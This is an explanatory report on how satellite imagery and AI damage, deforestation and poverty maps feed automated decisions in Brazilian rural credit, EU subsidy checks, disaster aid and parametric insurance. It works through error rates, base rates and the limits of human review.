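# Automated decisions from satellite data in disaster response and land use: accountability and human oversight

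## How does a satellite image become a government decision?

Governments, banks, insurers and aid agencies make some decisions based wholly or partly on satellite images of the Earth's surface. They use these images to decide where rescue teams go after an earthquake, which farmers receive subsidies or loans, and which illegally cleared land must stay out of use. The wider field is called Earth observation and covers measurement from satellites and, by extension, from aircraft and drones.

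Aerial photography of disasters is older than satellites. In 1906, the photographer George Lawrence used kites to lift a camera over San Francisco after the earthquake (Picchione, Council and colleagues, *Satellite Remote Sensing in Disaster Relief*, 2024). Brazil's space research institute, INPE, has mapped forest loss in the Amazon from satellite images since 1988. Satellite monitoring of farm subsidies is now compulsory in every European Union member state, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025*. Satellites are attractive partly because they can cover more ground than inspectors can. Brazil's federal environmental agency, Ibama, has 750 inspectors for the whole country (Mongabay, *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation*, 2026).

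Software and trained analysts turn the images into outputs, such as a damage class for a building or the outline of a forest clearing. A flag is an output that singles out a place for attention. A decision is the act that follows and affects people, such as a payment, a refusal or an order to stop farming.

A hypothetical farm in the Brazilian Amazon can show how a satellite image becomes a government decision. Its owner clears eight hectares of forest in 2025 and applies for a subsidised loan in early 2027. By then, a Brazilian rule should require banks to check large farms for recent clearing before lending. The rule first took effect in April 2026, but the National Monetary Council postponed it a month later to dates in 2027 and 2028, according to Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026).

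### From the image to the outline of a clearing

Optical satellites, much like digital cameras, record sunlight reflected from the ground. They record it in separate bands, such as blue, green, red and near infrared. Forest, bare soil and water look different because each material reflects these bands in its own proportions. Clouds block the view of optical satellites. Radar satellites can fill the gaps because they send out microwaves, which pass through cloud, and record the echo. However, Picchione and colleagues caution that reading a radar image takes specialised knowledge.

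Since 2024, analysts for Prodes, INPE's annual map of forest clearing, have worked from Sentinel-2 optical images and used Sentinel-1 radar where cloud hides the forest, according to INPE's guide to the data, *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026). The optical picture is a composite in which a computer keeps the best view of each point on the ground from sixteen days of images.

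Resolution is the size of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. A Sentinel-2 pixel in the Amazon map covers 10 metres by 10, so the eight-hectare clearing fills 800 pixels and is easy to see. A small house fills only one, so disaster work needs other satellites with finer resolution. For US emergency managers, Picchione and colleagues set 1 metre as an acceptable pixel size and rejected anything coarser than 3 metres. They also wanted a first product within 24 hours and judged it useless after 72, whereas a forest map can wait for the dry season.

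Software corrects a satellite image before anyone interprets it. The camera captures the edges of a scene at a slant, so a process called orthorectification shifts the pixels until every point appears as if seen from directly overhead. An error of a few pixels can make a clearing appear on the wrong property.

Then comes the reading. One common aid is a vegetation index, a single number for how green a pixel is. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near infrared strongly, so the most widespread index takes the difference between the two and divides it by their sum:

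NDVI = (near infrared − red) / (near infrared + red)

The normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI) is the difference between near-infrared and red reflectance divided by their sum. A dense canopy that reflects 50% of near infrared and 5% of red scores 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Bare soil that reflects 30% of near infrared and 20% of red scores 0.20. Scores taken over a season show when a meadow was green and when somebody mowed or ploughed it.

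Change detection compares images of the same place at different dates. For Prodes, analysts look for vegetation that was largely intact a year earlier and has since gone. A mask covers everything they mapped in previous years, so each clearing enters the record once. They judge by colour, texture, shape and context. Until 2022 they did this entirely by eye, and INPE is now introducing artificial intelligence for part of the work. A senior auditor reviews the whole map before publication, according to INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026). For the invented farm, the output is a dated polygon of eight hectares.

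### From the outline to a refused loan

Linking a polygon of cleared land to a landholder requires a property register. In Brazil that register is the Cadastro Ambiental Rural (CAR), in which landholders usually declare their own boundaries. The environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente) overlays Prodes polygons on CAR boundaries and adds up the clearing on each property since 31 July 2019. According to the ministry's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*, a property goes on the list if the total exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 in the Cerrado and Pantanal, or 2 in the country's other biomes. The bank checks the list and refuses a loan for a listed property unless the owner can document that the clearing was lawful.

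The Amazon figure comes from INPE's first maps, which were paper prints at a scale of 1:250,000. The smallest shape an analyst could draw on them was one square millimetre, or 6.25 hectares on the ground. Almeida and colleagues explain that INPE kept that minimum so the series would stay comparable. It now also determines which farms pass.

Property boundaries are another source of error. Prodes has a working scale of 1:75,000 and the CAR was never a precision survey, so INPE advises users to ignore any overlap that lies wholly within 60 metres of a property's edge, and specifically not to refuse credit because of one. The ministry describes its own step as a simple intersection and mentions no such margin. If a neighbour's clearing appears to extend 50 metres over the boundary for two kilometres, the overlap is ten hectares, which is negligible by INPE's standard but enough to put the wrong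 farm on the list.

People still do most of the image reading in this chain. Automation comes later, in the overlay and threshold steps, where nobody looks at individual farms.

### Four degrees of automation

Other decision processes follow the same steps but involve people differently. European paying agencies used to check about 5% of farmers each year, using one or two satellite images or a visit. Since 2023 they have monitored every declared parcel, according to EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023). Software follows each parcel through the season and looks for events such as mowing or ploughing. *DIAS for CAP Checks by Monitoring*, a guide from the EU's Joint Research Centre, calls this a "largely automated check". Each parcel then receives a colour. In Ireland, green means compliant, yellow means doubtful or inconclusive, and red means non-compliant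 with a possible cut in payment, according to gov.ie's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)*.

Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe how analysts at the UN Satellite Centre map damage after disasters. The analysts use a model to produce a heatmap of likely damage and examine the worst areas. They then train a second model on their own labels and correct its results before publishing a map.

It helps to sort such systems by what must happen between output and consequence.

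| Degree | Role of the output | Disaster response | Land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | An official weighs it with other information | An aid agency consults a damage map before it sends teams | A planning office consults a land-cover map before it drafts a zoning plan |
| Flag for review | A person examines the flagged place before anyone acts | A heatmap directs analysts to particular districts | A yellow flag leads a paying agency to ask a farmer for photographs |
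| Default decision with appeal | The measure takes effect and the person affected may contest it | An agency pays households inside a mapped flood zone and hears claims from those outside | Ibama embargoes cleared land from its offices and hears the owner's defence later |
| Automatic decision | The consequence follows with no human judgement of the case | An insurer pays once a satellite rainfall index crosses a trigger, a threshold fixed in advance | A bank's software rejects a loan application that matches a deforestation alert |

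The Brazilian credit rule is a default decision because the farm is ineligible until its owner shows otherwise. Brazil's development bank, BNDES, may be closer to the bottom row of the table, because it has a "fully automated" link between deforestation alerts and its lending platform, according to Visão Agro's *BNDES diz ter negado R$ 728 mi em crédito a produtores*.

A signature alone does not determine which row a system belongs in. A signed decision is still automatic in effect if the signer sees only the output, has no time to look further, or approves cases in bulk. This can happen with Brazilian embargoes. Rio de Janeiro's environmental agency, Inea (2025), defines the technical report in its remote embargo rules as an automatically generated document. At federal level, one signed act can cover many polygons, and Ibama later works out who did what, according to a technical note that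 the acting environment minister sent to the Senate in *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (Franco, 2026).

The share of cases that reviewers reject is weak evidence of how carefully they check them. In its remote operation, Ibama analysed 1,159 targets and issued 1,038 embargoes in 2024 (about 90%), then analysed 561 and issued 537 in 2025 (about 96%). These rates could mean either that the agency chose its targets well or that the review added little. According to Mongabay, an agent at a desk issues up to ten embargoes a day. That is one every 48 minutes in an eight-hour day, which is enough time to check permits and images properly. When a single notice covers hundreds of properties, agents don't have that much time for each one.

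### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

A false positive is a flag where there is no real case, and a false negative is a real case that the system misses. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags. Judging precision or recall requires the base rate, which is how common real cases are among all the places examined.

In a hypothetical region of 100,000 parcels, owners have illegally cleared 1%. A detector correctly classifies 95% of the illegal parcels and 95% of the lawful ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 illegal parcels and misses 50, but it also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 lawful parcels. An inspector therefore receives 5,900 flagged parcels, of which 950 were illegally cleared, a precision of 16%.

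Now move the same detector, unchanged, to places where illegal clearing is more common:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 50 | 16% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 90% | 85,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 99% |

In general, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of lawful parcels that the detector wrongly flags:

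precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. Overall accuracy does not show this, since a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time in the 1% region.

The accuracy figures that agencies publish should be read with care. INPE reports that independent validators checked 1,495 sample points on the 2022 Amazon map and found an overall accuracy of 98.8%. That figure counts correct answers of "still forest" as well as "cleared", so it does not measure the precision of a flag. The technical note that Franco forwarded cites more useful figures, with omission errors of 7% and inclusion errors of 1.5%. On the usual definitions, these imply a recall of 93% and a precision of 98.5%, far better than the invented detector. BNDES's figures are consistent with this. Its active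 alerts equalled 1.12% of nearly 309,000 loan requests, so the system can hardly be flagging 5% of lawful applicants.

These rates are for finding clearings, but the decision depends on whether a clearing is illegal. The probability that it is depends on how much of the region's clearing is illegal. Mongabay puts illegal felling at around 90% of the total in the Amazon, so a confirmed clearing there is probably an offence, even before anyone checks for a permit. Where authorised clearing is common, that inference fails, however accurate the map is. In damage mapping, by contrast, intact buildings usually far outnumber ruined ones, and Bromley and colleagues found that this scarcity of ruined buildings can hinder their model.

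False negatives draw fewer complaints because the people who benefit have no reason to object. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Wisentainer, 2026) describes deforested farms in Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit which banks might have refused under the postponed rule. The banks did not yet have to use a detector, so these cases were not detector failures.

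### Reading errors, register errors and rule errors

A wrong decision can start at any of three points in the chain, and the remedy differs with each.

A reading error is a misreading of the image, such as taking a shadow for water or giving a clearing the wrong year. Dates matter because the credit rule counts only clearing after July 2019. Up to 2024, landholders and others had contested 683 of the 6.5 million polygons in the Prodes record. INPE promises to answer each challenge within 60 days. It deleted 2.48% of the contested polygons, about 17, and changed the date of 43%, which was the most common result. The small number of challenges is poor evidence of quality, though INPE offers it as such, because people contest a polygon only if they know about it and it harms them.

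Even when a satellite image is right, the land record it is compared with can be wrong. For example, an owner's registered boundary may include a strip of a neighbour's land. Mato Grosso has more than 160,000 registrations covering 83% of the state, and the main challenge now is to validate them, according to ICV's *Análise comparativa do mapeamento declarado no CAR em MT* (2025). Permit records also have gaps. Ibama checks the federal permit system before it embargoes land, but in May 2024 that system held only 87 permits from the states' own databases; a year later it held 1,199. An owner whose permit was missing from the system could look like an offender. Ibama also consults some state databases directly, which should catch some of the missing permits.

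In a rule error, the image and the register are both correct but the rule gives the wrong result. Prodes records the loss of vegetation, and its map includes authorised clearings as well as illegal ones, even after the forest has grown back. *CMN endurece regras do Proagro e adia exigências ambientais para crédito* (Pastl, 2026) gives a lawyer's example of land in Rio Grande do Sul that lost its vegetation in the 2024 floods and may appear in the data although nobody broke the law. Rule errors also allow plainly illegal clearing to pass, such as six hectares in the Amazon, which fall below the credit threshold.

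The ministry acknowledges the gap in its method and states that an overlap creates no presumption of illegality, but the bank still starts from the list. Asking INPE for a revision does not help a farmer whose clearing is lawful, because INPE removes a polygon only when it does not match the image, and the image does show the clearing. The farmer has to take the permit to the bank, and the credit rules set no deadline for the bank to examine it, according to Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026).

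## How well do damage maps and poverty maps find the people who need help?

In the first hours after an earthquake, aid agencies have to decide where to send search teams and how much shelter to prepare, often using damage maps that nobody has checked on the ground. Even an accurate damage map may not show who most needs help. A ruined warehouse and a ruined home can look the same on it, and a poor family whose house still stands may need help more than a rich one whose house has fallen. Some cash programmes therefore start from estimates of poverty.

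### How software grades a building

The standard method of mapping damage compares an image from before the disaster with one from after it. Software aligns the two images and overlays building outlines, which come from open databases or from a model that traces buildings in the images. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, then compares the two images and assigns each building a damage class. One widely used scale has four classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed.

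Many developers train these networks on xBD, a public collection that covers 19 disasters and more than 850,000 labelled buildings. The best networks are accurate on xBD but less reliable in a live response, as Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues explain in *HASTE* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft's AI for Good lab. The earlier image may be years old or missing, and the new one may come from a different satellite at a different angle. Damage also varies by disaster. A tornado can tear off a roof, while a flood can ruin the ground floor and leave the roof whole. In 2020, Valentijn and colleagues tested models across 13 disasters and found that they were less accurate on disasters they had not been trained on.

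Microsoft's lab trains a new model for each disaster. After the earthquake that hit Mandalay in Myanmar, Juan Lavista Ferres of the lab told Fortune (2025) that disasters and satellite images differ too much for one model to work every time.

### Fitting a model to one disaster

Google and the World Food Programme developed SKAI, a damage-mapping tool that the UN Satellite Centre has used in its operations since late 2025. UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, counts 11 deployments in nine countries so far. SKAI can produce a damage heatmap using only an image taken after the disaster. To adapt the model, analysts label the damage to a sample of buildings by comparing images from before and after the disaster. They use stratified sampling, drawing separately from different groups of buildings so that the sample doesn't miss the few destroyed buildings among thousands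 of intact ones.

Bromley and colleagues found that their best models needed at least 500 examples of each class, but a small disaster may not damage that many buildings. In tests on nine past emergencies, SKAI reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more when analysts supplied a large and balanced sample, so up to a quarter of the labels could still be wrong. On average, the team covered seven times the area with SKAI and reached a first finding six times faster, in less than a day.

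UN Global Pulse reports that newer Google models have since improved the system. The current interface produces a first map with no extra training and makes labelling optional, so an agency in a hurry can skip the step that fits the model to the disaster.

Microsoft's equivalent is HASTE, a web platform for analysts who don't write code. It offers two methods, and both can work without an image from before the disaster.

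In the first method, an analyst draws shapes around examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background. A neural network trains on that single scene and then labels every pixel in it. The analyst can also outline a wide area that is plainly undamaged. Training then penalises any prediction of damage inside that area, which is a cheap way to reduce false positives. Finally, the software calculates a damaged fraction for each building:

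damaged fraction = pixels in the footprint labelled damaged / valid pixels in the footprint

A building with 400 valid pixels, 100 of them labelled damaged, scores 0.25. The software repeats the calculation with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the footprint, in case the outline is slightly out of place or rubble has spilled beyond it. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two.

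The percentage on a HASTE damage map is the share of a building's outline that looks damaged from above, so a building with a broken column and an undamaged roof could score zero. The percentage is easy to mistake for the severity of the damage. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, HASTE maps coloured buildings in bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, and RTVE's *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados* (2026) described the result as a level of damage from slight to extreme.

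In the second method, a model that has already trained on other images turns each building into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and labels them. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then finds a weight for each number and estimates the probability of damage:

P(damaged) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the building's list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The calculation runs in a web browser and can start after three labels. It updates within seconds, so the analyst sees how each new label changes the map.

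Robinson and colleagues tested this second method on xBD. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 1% of the labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best versions scored 0.84, while a conventional network trained on the same labels scored 0.77. With all the labels, the conventional network scored 0.88. These tests are preliminary, and xBD's images line up with its building outlines better than most emergency images do. The tests also provide little evidence about the accuracy of the maps of Jamaica, Madagascar and Venezuela, because the lab used the first method for those.

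### Image checks and ground checks

To check a finished map, an analyst can judge a sample of buildings by eye from the images and compare the answers with the software's. This is quick, but it measures only whether the software's answers match an expert's reading of the images. If a roof hides the damage, both will miss it and the check will not reveal the error.

Comparisons with observations on the ground are more informative, but only the first two rows of this table report such comparisons. Low recall means a map misses much of the damage, and low precision means many of the places it marks as damaged are false alarms.

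| Map | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork, US, tornado, 2023 | Field data | 80% | 86% |
| Turkey, health facilities, earthquakes, 2023 | Ground truth | 43% | Depends on base rate |
| Black River, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 | Expert reading of images | 96% | 82% |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 | Expert reading of images | 86% | 71% |
| St Elizabeth, Jamaica, hurricane, 2025 (aircraft images) | Expert reading of images | 76% | 91% |
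| Toamasina, Madagascar, cyclone, February 2026 | Expert reading of images | 97% | 79% |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, cyclone, March 2026 | Expert reading of images | 83% | 87% |

The Rolling Fork figures come from *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023), written with the American Red Cross. The Rolling Fork damage map took less than two hours per satellite scene to produce and missed one in five damaged buildings.

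The Microsoft lab's earthquake map of Turkey did much worse. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) laid it over the locations of health facilities and checked it against ground truth. The map flagged only 43% of the damaged facilities, though it correctly left 94% of the undamaged ones unflagged, according to a report by Robinson and colleagues that cites the study.

In a hypothetical province with 1,000 clinics, 100 of them damaged, a map with those rates would flag 43 of the damaged clinics and 54 of the 900 undamaged ones. An agency that visited only flagged clinics would make 97 visits, more than half of them to undamaged buildings, and would miss 57 damaged clinics.

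The choice of software also matters. Agreement between the Microsoft map and a comparable Google model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement between the maps was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two agencies that relied on different maps could easily have sent their first teams to different hospitals.

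When the researchers combined the predictions over an area, sensitivity (recall) rose to 71%, though false alarms also increased. That supports using such a map to rank neighbourhoods, but not to decide whether a particular clinic is safe or a particular family qualifies for compensation.

SKAI's best-known figures come from Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The UN Satellite Centre used SKAI to give preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres. UN Global Pulse reports that the results had an r² of 0.84 to 0.94 when compared with maps that analysts made by hand, and it considers anything above 0.8 fit for operational use. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If it is the square of the correlation, as the description suggests, a map that found exactly half the damaged buildings in every district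 would score 1. High values are therefore good evidence that SKAI identifies the worst-hit districts, but weak evidence that it gets the total or any single house right. The analysts' maps were also interpretations of images, so they may contain errors too.

### What overhead images leave out

Cloud caused the largest gap in the Jamaican maps. It hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in the Black River area, or 59%, and 17,000 of 61,000 in Montego Bay. The 96% recall for Black River applies only to buildings visible in the satellite images. HASTE marks the others as unknown, and a coordinator who treats "unknown" as "undamaged" would miss any damage to more than half the area's buildings.

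The lab used its validation sample to estimate that 31,000 buildings were damaged across Black River, with a 95% confidence interval from 26,000 to 37,000. An agency ordering tarpaulins would do better to plan for that range than to count the buildings marked red on the map.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that, even under a clear sky, their maps omit interior damage under an intact roof. This matters most after an earthquake, which can crack walls and columns without bringing the building down. The basic calculation also counts only damage inside a building's footprint, so it leaves out rubble that has fallen into the street. Robinson and colleagues think this helps explain why the Turkish map missed so many damaged facilities.

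Damage maps can miss small or newly built homes. The lab's totals for Jamaica and its first total for Toamasina cover only buildings larger than 50 square metres. Building footprints from an old base map may omit houses built since. Where poor families live in small houses or new informal settlements, these gaps would leave out the people least able to rebuild.

Recovery in Toamasina was also hard to track from satellite images. The lab estimated that 23,000 buildings there were damaged in February 2026, and 13,000 in March over a smaller part of the city. Many buildings that the software classed as damaged in February appeared undamaged in March. Residents may have repaired them, or the model may have classified the same roof differently in a different image. Robinson and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, so the March map is a poor basis for ending a family's aid.

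In Venezuela, the lab mapped about 72,000 buildings along 210 square kilometres of the La Guaira coast. HASTE flagged 8,410 as damaged and could not assess 3,004 because of cloud, according to Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones tras los terremotos*. tportal's *Analiza razmjera katastrofe* reported that NASA and researchers in Oregon compared radar images from before and after the earthquakes and estimated nearly 59,000 damaged or destroyed buildings. The two figures need not conflict, because HASTE covered one stretch of coast and classified what was visible in ordinary images, while the radar analysis looked for sudden changes in the ground and in buildings. A reader who saw only one figure, without its area or method, could get a very different idea of the disaster from a reader who saw only the other.

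### Drones bring different errors

Drones can fly below clouds, and their images are about ten times sharper than those from the best commercial satellites. The results in this part come from drone images, so they do not carry over directly to satellite maps.

Researchers at Texas A&M University built a damage classifier, later named CLARKE, and deployed it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, according to Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*. Before deployment, the team tested it on four disasters that it had kept out of the training data. The model's macro F1 was 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

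F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the scores for all the damage classes with equal weight, so a model can't score well just by recognising intact houses. In the field, building outlines often did not line up with the drone images. This mismatch cut performance by at least 39%, and staff had to move outlines by hand.

In May 2026, an updated version of the system was used in CURSE'26, an emergency exercise in Florida and Missouri. Drone teams supplied nine mosaics containing 320 buildings. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a micro F1 of 0.834 for buildings and calls that part of the system mature.

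The score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored about 90%. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, and micro F1, which pools all the buildings, equals the share of correct labels when each building gets exactly one. Manzini and colleagues concede that an exercise without a disaster is a weak test of the model. It was a better test of false alarms, because most of the buildings were intact.

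The road classifier failed that test. It labelled 35.3% of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%, and in one mosaic it marked nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. A dispatcher who trusted it could have sent ambulances away from open routes. The researchers traced the errors to shadows, dark tar, trees and, above all, road lines that did not match the image. When a line from a public map is a few metres off, the software classifies the verge instead of the road. They concluded that the road classifier was not ready for use.

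Mapped road lines are commonly misplaced in drone work. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, labelled 657 kilometres of road from ten US disasters and found that about 9% of the mapped lines lay off the actual road. Leaving them uncorrected would have mislabelled about 8% of the damaged or blocked stretches. The researchers note that satellite images don't show this kind of uneven misalignment.

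Both deployments relied on a person to check the maps before they reached emergency managers. At CURSE'26, a data manager skilled in machine learning did this. Manzini and colleagues warn that a casual glance would not be enough, and that developers who let unchecked maps through might be legally liable for the harm.

The people who receive the maps may not catch errors. The researchers trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies before the 2025 hurricane season, and only one of the participants' questions was about how well the model performed. Most wanted to know whether its files would work with their existing software. That concern is reasonable in an emergency, but it leaves the data manager as the main safeguard against errors.

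### Which decisions the maps changed

In the documented cases, damage maps have served only as advice, and the evidence that they led to better decisions is thin.

The clearest link between a map and a decision is in Jamaica. The UN Development Programme used the Satellite Centre's maps to estimate the amount and location of debris left by Hurricane Melissa, which totalled more than 4.8 million tonnes. UN Global Pulse reports that this took days instead of weeks, that the analysis helped set priorities for clearance, and that the prime minister referred to it in a briefing to Parliament. This kind of map suits debris clearance because clearance depends on totals by area, so an error over one house matters little.

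In Venezuela, Catholic Relief Services and its local partner Caritas used maps from HASTE to identify badly hit areas and set priorities for aid, according to a Microsoft report of September 2026 summarised in Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). The UN's humanitarian coordination office also passed the maps to other organisations. The article says that these uses do not show how many lives the maps saved.

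The same account says HASTE informed decisions within an hour of the Colombian earthquake of August 2026, but it does not say which decisions. The timing is also doubtful, because a satellite must first pass over the area. After the earthquakes in Venezuela, the first images were ready in about 24 hours, according to RTVE. The hour may have been counted from when the images arrived.

Colombia's disaster agency counted damage separately, and four days after the earthquake it had recorded 79,108 damaged homes and 13,077 destroyed ones, according to PAHO's *Natural Hazards Monitoring* (2026). Such a count gives no early picture of individual streets, but it shows that ground reports can cover a large area within days. Researchers could also test satellite maps against the records behind the count. They would have to wait until those records stop changing, because Makdisi, Loos and Rincon (2026),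 in *Phase 1 Response to M 7.4 San José del Palmar, Colombia Earthquake*, warn that their own expert assessment from the first week had only limited checks on the ground.

Agencies document speed better than any other benefit. After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, images became available at 9 am and the Microsoft lab delivered its assessment by 1 pm. Ya Libnan reports that the World Food Programme puts SKAI at 13 times faster and 77% cheaper than manual methods. These figures cover the time and cost of making a map, which is one step among several. At CURSE'26, the software took about three and a half minutes, but uploading the images took around an hour, even with the phone networks intact.

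None of these figures shows whether help reached people sooner or reached different people. Manzini and colleagues say they have no meaningful measurements yet of their system's impact. An agency could collect some with little effort by asking coordinators to rank districts before and after they see the map, then comparing both rankings with later field surveys.

### Choosing who receives money

Cash programmes face a harder problem than rescue teams do, because they must decide who gets paid. Satellite images don't show income, so poverty maps estimate it from visible features such as roofs, roads and night-time lights. Researchers train a model to link these features to the answers from household surveys, then apply it to places that weren't surveyed to estimate an average for each area.

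Togo's Novissi programme used satellite poverty maps to choose areas and mobile-phone data to choose people within them. Each stage can exclude people in need. A programme's exclusion error is the share of poor people it fails to reach.

Suppose a country has 100 districts of 10,000 people each. In the 20 poorest districts, 60% of people are poor, and in the other 80, 15% are. Each group of districts then contains 120,000 poor people. A programme that pays everyone in the poorest 20 districts reaches half of the country's poor, an exclusion error of 50%, and also pays 80,000 people who are not poor. The exclusion error arises even though the map is perfect, because half of the poor live in better-off districts.

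If a second stage uses phone data to select 120,000 people in those 20 districts, and 70% of its choices are right, the programme pays 84,000 poor people and 36,000 others. It wastes less money, but its exclusion error rises to 65% because it now misses poor people inside the chosen districts as well. It can lower the error again only by spending the savings on more people elsewhere. The model also can't select people without phones, because it has no phone data for them.

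Poverty maps also contain errors, which can differ between urban and rural areas. If towns are richer on average, a model can achieve a good national score largely by telling towns from villages, but it may be poor at telling one village from another, which is what a rural programme needs. It can also miss poor families in cities, whose homes share a map square with offices and wealthier streets. A single national accuracy figure hides both problems, so a government should ask for separate urban and rural results. It should also ask how the whole programme's exclusion error compares with that of the available alternatives, such as a household survey or an existing social register.

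Decisions based on a poverty map can also be more automated than those based on a damage map. A rescue coordinator can still send a team to a street that the damage map leaves blank. But if eligibility for aid depends on a district list and a computed score, and no official examines individual cases, the refusal is automatic. A family outside the chosen districts would then need a way to apply or appeal, because officials would not find it through the map or the phone data.

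## What happens when a satellite index or forecast releases disaster money?

Satellite data can also determine when an insurer or aid fund pays out, and how much. The insurer or fund compares a number, such as a season's rainfall, with a trigger, the threshold that the parties agreed on months earlier. If the rain falls short, the money goes out without anyone inspecting a field. The decision to pay is automatic, but people choose which number to use, the threshold and the assumptions behind both before the season begins.

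### How a trigger works

An index is a number that stands in for a loss. Many drought policies pay nothing while rainfall stays above the trigger, the full sum once it drops below a lower limit called the exit, and a proportion in between:

payment = sum insured × (trigger − index) / (trigger − exit)

Suppose a farmer insures a crop for $100, with a trigger of 300 mm of rain and an exit of 100 mm. The policy pays $50 if 200 mm falls during the season, but nothing if 320 mm falls, even if the crop fails.

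Donors and insurers like such rules because nobody has to count losses before paying. Governments can plan around the payment because they know its terms in advance. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, can use past rainfall to estimate how often they will have to pay. The rules also limit people's influence over payments. A farmer can't change the rainfall and gains nothing by neglecting an insured crop, and a local official can't increase a friend's payment by exaggerating the loss.

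The drawback of paying by an index is basis risk, the risk that it pays too little, too much or nothing compared with the real loss. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an early example from Malawi. For four years the government held drought contracts tied to a national average. They never paid, although there were droughts, because enough rain always fell somewhere else in the country. If half a country gets 300 mm and the other half 700 mm, the average is 500 mm, so a contract that pays only when the average falls below 450 mm pays nothing for a disaster in the dry half.

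Basis risk can also come from timing, since a season's total rainfall may look normal even if no rain fell while the crop was flowering. Pests and hail, which a rainfall index doesn't measure, can destroy a crop even in a year of good rain. People who receive too much money rarely complain, so the public mostly hears about losses the index missed.

### Paying before the disaster

Some aid agencies practice anticipatory action, which means releasing money based on a forecast, before a flood or drought peaks. The agency sets the trigger, the amount and the recipients before a disaster threatens. When a forecast passes a first threshold, staff check their recipient lists and payment system. When a later, more reliable forecast passes a second threshold, the fund releases the money and families receive it by phone, ideally a few days before the peak.

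Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the designers have to choose how often to pay for nothing. A simple rule compares the cost of acting, C, with the loss that early action prevents, L. If p is the probability of the disaster, acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose $50 lets a family move its animals and grain to high ground, which saves $125 if a flood comes. Paying the family makes sense when the probability of a flood exceeds 40%. The table covers one such family over 100 hypothetical rainy seasons, 20 of which bring a severe flood.

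| Trigger | Payments | Payments followed by a flood | Floods missed | Total paid | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 18 | 2 | $2,000 | $2,250 | $250 |
| Medium | 22 | 14 | 6 | $1,100 | $1,750 | $650 |
| High | 10 | 9 | 11 | $500 | $1,125 | $625 |

The medium and high triggers have almost the same net gain, but the high trigger leaves the family without help in 11 floods out of 20. A donor worried about stories of wasted aid might still prefer the high trigger, because only one in ten of its payments goes out when there is no flood. The calculation also slightly overstates the loss from false alarms, since a poor family that receives $50 in a dry year keeps the money.

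Designers know less about the $125 than about the other figures. To estimate it, an evaluator has to compare families who received money before a flood with similar families who received it afterwards or not at all, because interviews with recipients alone can't show what the early payment prevented.

### Malawi's drought policy

In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose insurance company covers member governments. The agency's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite estimates of rainfall to calculate whether a chosen reference crop received the water it needed. It combines any shortfall with fixed data on household vulnerability to estimate how many people are affected, then calculates the cost of helping them.

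According to Reeves, Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. The policy would pay if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that the response would cost more than $58.58 million. Malawi would then receive a share of the cost above that amount, up to $30 million.

After a disastrous 2015/16 season, the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, a government committee working with UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The insurer's model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, so the policy paid nothing. The model also placed those people in the centre of the country, whereas field surveys found the worst hunger in the south.

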